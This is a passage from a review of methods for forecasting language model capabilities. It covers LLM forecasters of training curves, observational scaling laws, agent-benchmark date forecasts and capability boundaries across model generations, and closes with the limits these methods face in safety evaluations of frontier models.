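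NeuNeu's 80% intervals contained 77.6% of the results, but such an average can hide large differences between tasks, as it did for the medical classifiers. The test included only classification tasks, so it doesn't cover problems like those in GSM8K, where a model has to write its own answer.

### Language models as forecasters

A researcher who watches a training run also knows its settings and has usually read the code. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether general-purpose language models can use this kind of information. They collected 682 public training runs and gave each forecaster the first 20% of the curve, the settings, a description of the experiment and excerpts from the code. The forecaster then predicted training loss or reward, not benchmark accuracy, at eight later points on the curve.

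Zhao and colleagues compared 11 language models with eight baselines, including fitted curves, general time-series models and predictors trained on past runs. They scored every forecast relative to repeating the curve's last observed value. If the loss is 3.0 after a fifth of the run and 2.5 at the point to be predicted, repeating the last value gives an error of 0.5. A forecast with an error of 0.15 removes 70% of that error, so its skill is 0.70. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a forecast worse than repeating the last value has a negative skill.

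| Type of run | Runs in the benchmark | Best language model's skill | Best curve fitter's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 150 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | 150 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning | 150 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Runs uploaded by the public | 232 | 0.31 | 0.07 |

On pretraining runs, the best language model, Claude Opus 5, did only slightly better than LC-PFN, which uses no information about the experiment. The gap was much larger on reinforcement learning runs, where the curves are noisy and their early shape does little to predict the rest. Information about the experiment raised Claude Opus 5's skill on these runs from 0.33 to 0.43. Prior knowledge also mattered more when the forecasters received less of the curve. In a smaller test with only the first 10% of each run, the two strongest language models had a skill of 0.51 to 0.54, compared with 0.18 for LC-PFN.

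In one test, Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and altered the code of half of them so that the token embeddings stopped learning partway through the run, after the first 20%. The early loss curve therefore could not reveal the change. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs. Choosing the run that was ahead at the 20% mark was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would add 0.098 to the final loss, and the actual increase was 0.116.

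Here the language models used knowledge of how training works to predict an effect absent from the data, as a mechanistic prior should. But all 36 pairs involved the same change, and it isn't surprising that a model learns less when part of it stops learning. The result would be more impressive for a change whose effect experts couldn't guess.

Learned predictors rely heavily on similar past runs. One baseline, a network retrained on the team's collection, had a skill of 0.79 when its training data included other runs from the same sweep (a set of runs that differ in a few settings). Without them, its skill fell to 0.28. In a separate test, adding the three most similar runs from a database of 1,726 to the prompt cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. With only 17 runs in the database, the nearest run was less similar, so the reduction was only about 10% and could have been chance. A GP depends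 on nearby runs in much the same way.

Zhao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter language model on collections of up to 8,727 public runs. It matched the best general-purpose models on loss curves, but its forecasting skill on reinforcement learning fell from −0.08 with the smallest collection to −0.64 with the largest. On 129 loss curves from later runs, a set of decision trees trained on past runs had a skill of 0.76, slightly above the 0.74 of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so forecasting smooth curves doesn't require a language model.

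None of the methods reliably identified runs that were going to fail. When a failure was only 2% of the training budget away, the best language models ranked the failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four, compared with half the time for guessing.

### A few scores in place of many benchmarks

A forecast that needs results from the start of a training run comes too late for someone planning that run. An alternative is to look for patterns across finished models. For *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few weighted averages of the scores can summarize most of the differences between models. The first, PC-1, works as a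 measure of general capability and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The first three together accounted for about 97%.

Within each family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the slopes differed. A tenfold increase in compute raised it by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.17 for Pythia. Ruan and colleagues assumed that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that the same S-curve relates capability to the score on a harder task in every family.

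They fitted this model to 47 language models with no more training compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then tested it on 30 larger ones. On four tasks known for sudden improvements, the typical error was between 6 and 11 percentage points, compared with 11 to 35 points for S-curves fitted directly to training compute. The team also published its formulas in advance, and four months later the forecasts held up well on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

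On its own, the method can't forecast a new model's results before training, because finding the model's capability scores requires testing it on the standard benchmarks. A forecaster could predict the scores from compute instead, but would need several smaller models from the same family to estimate that family's slope.

### Six routes to a forecast

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six methods for predicting the best benchmark score that any model will reach by a given date. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, then predicts the score directly or through a measure of general capability. That measure is either PC-1 or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The methods that use such a measure predict it with a straight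 line in compute or time, then convert it into a benchmark score with an S-curve.

The team sorted 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each route to the earlier groups and predicted the next one. The table gives typical errors, in percentage points, for the leading models.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
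| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date was a better predictor than compute on both indirect routes, probably because it reflects improvements in training recipes as well as growth in compute. A forecaster who uses it assumes that both will continue at their past pace. However, the data included few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

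Pimpale and colleagues nevertheless used the route from release date through Elo to make such forecasts, because both quantities are public for nearly all leading models. They made separate forecasts for low and high effort in setting up the agent. Low effort meant a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools, with a limit of 50 messages per problem. High effort included the best results on public leaderboards. Cybench tests cybersecurity skills. RE-Bench tests machine learning research, and a score of 1 on it matches human experts.

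| Benchmark | January 2026, simple scaffold | January 2026, best setups | Threshold and predicted date | 95% interval for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (best setups) | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (best setups) | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (simple scaffold) | August 2025 to May 2033 |

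*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the work, says that some of the team considered the estimates too conservative. Almost all the models in the fit date from when progress depended mainly on pretraining and developers had not yet trained models to reason at length before answering. Both publications date from early 2025 and don't report how the forecasts turned out. A fair check has to match the setup as well as the date. The 54% forecast is for the team's own scaffold, so a record score from a developer's more elaborate setup can't confirm or refute it.

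### Boundaries that moved and boundaries that held

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested whether patterns from one generation of models apply to the next. They used about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard. Nearly all had undergone post-training, the stages after pretraining that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. For each amount of pretraining compute, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models do not exceed.

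They chose the 98th percentile over the maximum because a single model's score can be misleading. One version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 48% on the hardest problems in MATH, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%. A score that far above the others may reflect training on the test questions.

The boundary is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. The fit penalizes the boundary 49 times as heavily for being too low as for being too high by the same amount, so that the curve follows the top of the data. Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, then fitted the boundary to one period and tested it on the next.

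On four of the six benchmarks, covering general knowledge, science and several kinds of reasoning, the share of new models under the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. A boundary can meet that standard and still be inaccurate. At 96%, twice as many models as intended exceed it, and even if the boundary is far too high, the share is off by only two points because it can't go above 100%. The penalty used for fitting is a better measure, because it also depends on the distance between scores and boundary. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's penalty on new models was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignored compute. Compute therefore helps to predict the boundary, but by less than the shares near 98% might suggest.

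The boundary on the hardest MATH problems kept moving up, and newer models exceeded it more often than expected. The boundary for following instructions also moved at first, though by less. In a separate fit by model size, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on these MATH problems between the earliest and latest models, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Part of both increases probably comes from training models of the same size on more text, which adds compute. That can explain why scores on MMLU-Pro rose at a fixed model size while its boundary at fixed compute hardly moved.

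Zhang and colleagues then evaluated about 2,400 other models released between April 2024 and March 2026, including new families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on most benchmarks. The main exceptions were again in mathematics, mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

In the tests from one period to the next, the team included only amounts of compute that occurred in both periods. The results therefore show whether the relationship between compute and scores stays the same over time, but not whether it extends to larger models. A developer could still be wrong about a model ten times larger, even after finding that the boundary had been stable for years.

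### From a small run to a frontier evaluation

A scaling ladder usually consists of pretrained models tested under simple conditions. The model that a safety team has to evaluate has been through post-training, may use tools and can reason for a long time. Post-training, tool use and reasoning time are inputs to the "simulator" that stay fixed in the small runs, and an emulator can't learn the effect of an input that never varies.

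Post-training matters more for some benchmarks than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. A ladder of pretrained models should therefore predict a finished model's knowledge better than its ability to solve hard math problems. On public leaderboards of leading models, many of them closed, math scores did not increase with pretraining compute, while scores on a set of graduate-level science questions clearly did.

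The scaffold can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold, but 62% with the best public scaffold known to use that model. The forecasts reach 90% in March 2026 with the best setups and in January 2028, nearly two years later, with the simple one. The better scaffold raised the model's log-odds of success by 1.2. If it gave every later model the same boost, a model that scored 54% with the simple scaffold would score 80% with the better one. The forecast for the best setups was 87%, probably because it also extrapolates past improvements in scaffolds.

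Some models benefit more than others from reasoning before they answer. Ruan and colleagues fitted two S-curves to GSM8K scores, one for models that answered directly and one for models that wrote out their reasoning first. Their formulas let us calculate accuracy from a model's capability, measured as the compute a Llama 2 model would need to match it.

| Equivalent training compute (FLOPs) | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
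|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| 10²³ | 7.0% | 19.0% |
| 10²⁴ | 18.2% | 64.3% |

Written reasoning adds half a percentage point at the smallest size and 46 points at the largest. A developer who tried it on small models and dropped it as useless would badly underestimate the large one. But when the team fitted both curves only to the weaker models, the curves predicted the stronger models' scores fairly accurately. A forecaster can therefore treat a known technique as another input and extrapolate its effect. This doesn't help with techniques that nobody has invented yet, which in early 2024 included long reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

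New recipes are the hardest change to allow for, as the moving boundary in mathematics shows. Describing the new recipe to the predictor might help. It did when Zhao and colleagues told language models about the change in the code, but they tested only one simple change in a small model.

### What was new about the test models

The studies tested different kinds of novelty, and their forecasters had different amounts of information about the model they were predicting.

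| Study | Larger scale | New model family | New training method | Information about the target model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Yes, up to 12 times the parameters | Yes | New architecture and text, but no post-training | First 20% of its run |
| Zhao and colleagues | Not tested separately | New sweeps and sources | One described change to the code | First 20% of its run, settings and code |
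| Ruan and colleagues | Yes | Yes, including later releases | Known prompting techniques only | Its scores on other benchmarks |
| Pimpale and colleagues | Mixed with the other two | Mixed with the other two | Mixed with the other two | Release date or training compute, depending on the route |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, whatever newer developers used | Pretraining compute |

The clearest successes at larger scale, NeuNeu and the observational scaling laws, both relied on measurements of the target model. Those measurements show how a new model family differs from earlier ones, so forecasters don't have to guess. The Delphi forecasts didn't use such measurements, but their target used the same recipe as the small runs. A company planning its next leading model usually has neither measurements of that model nor small runs that used the same recipe.

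Pimpale and colleagues' backtest comes closest to that situation, and even its best route had a typical error of 8 points over short periods. The backtest also can't separate errors caused by larger size from errors caused by new training recipes, because newer models usually had both.

Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for models that exceed the old boundary and refitting it when too many do. This is a sensible way to update a forecast for most purposes. But it takes several such models to show that the boundary has moved, and if the ability is dangerous, a safety team needs to predict the first one.
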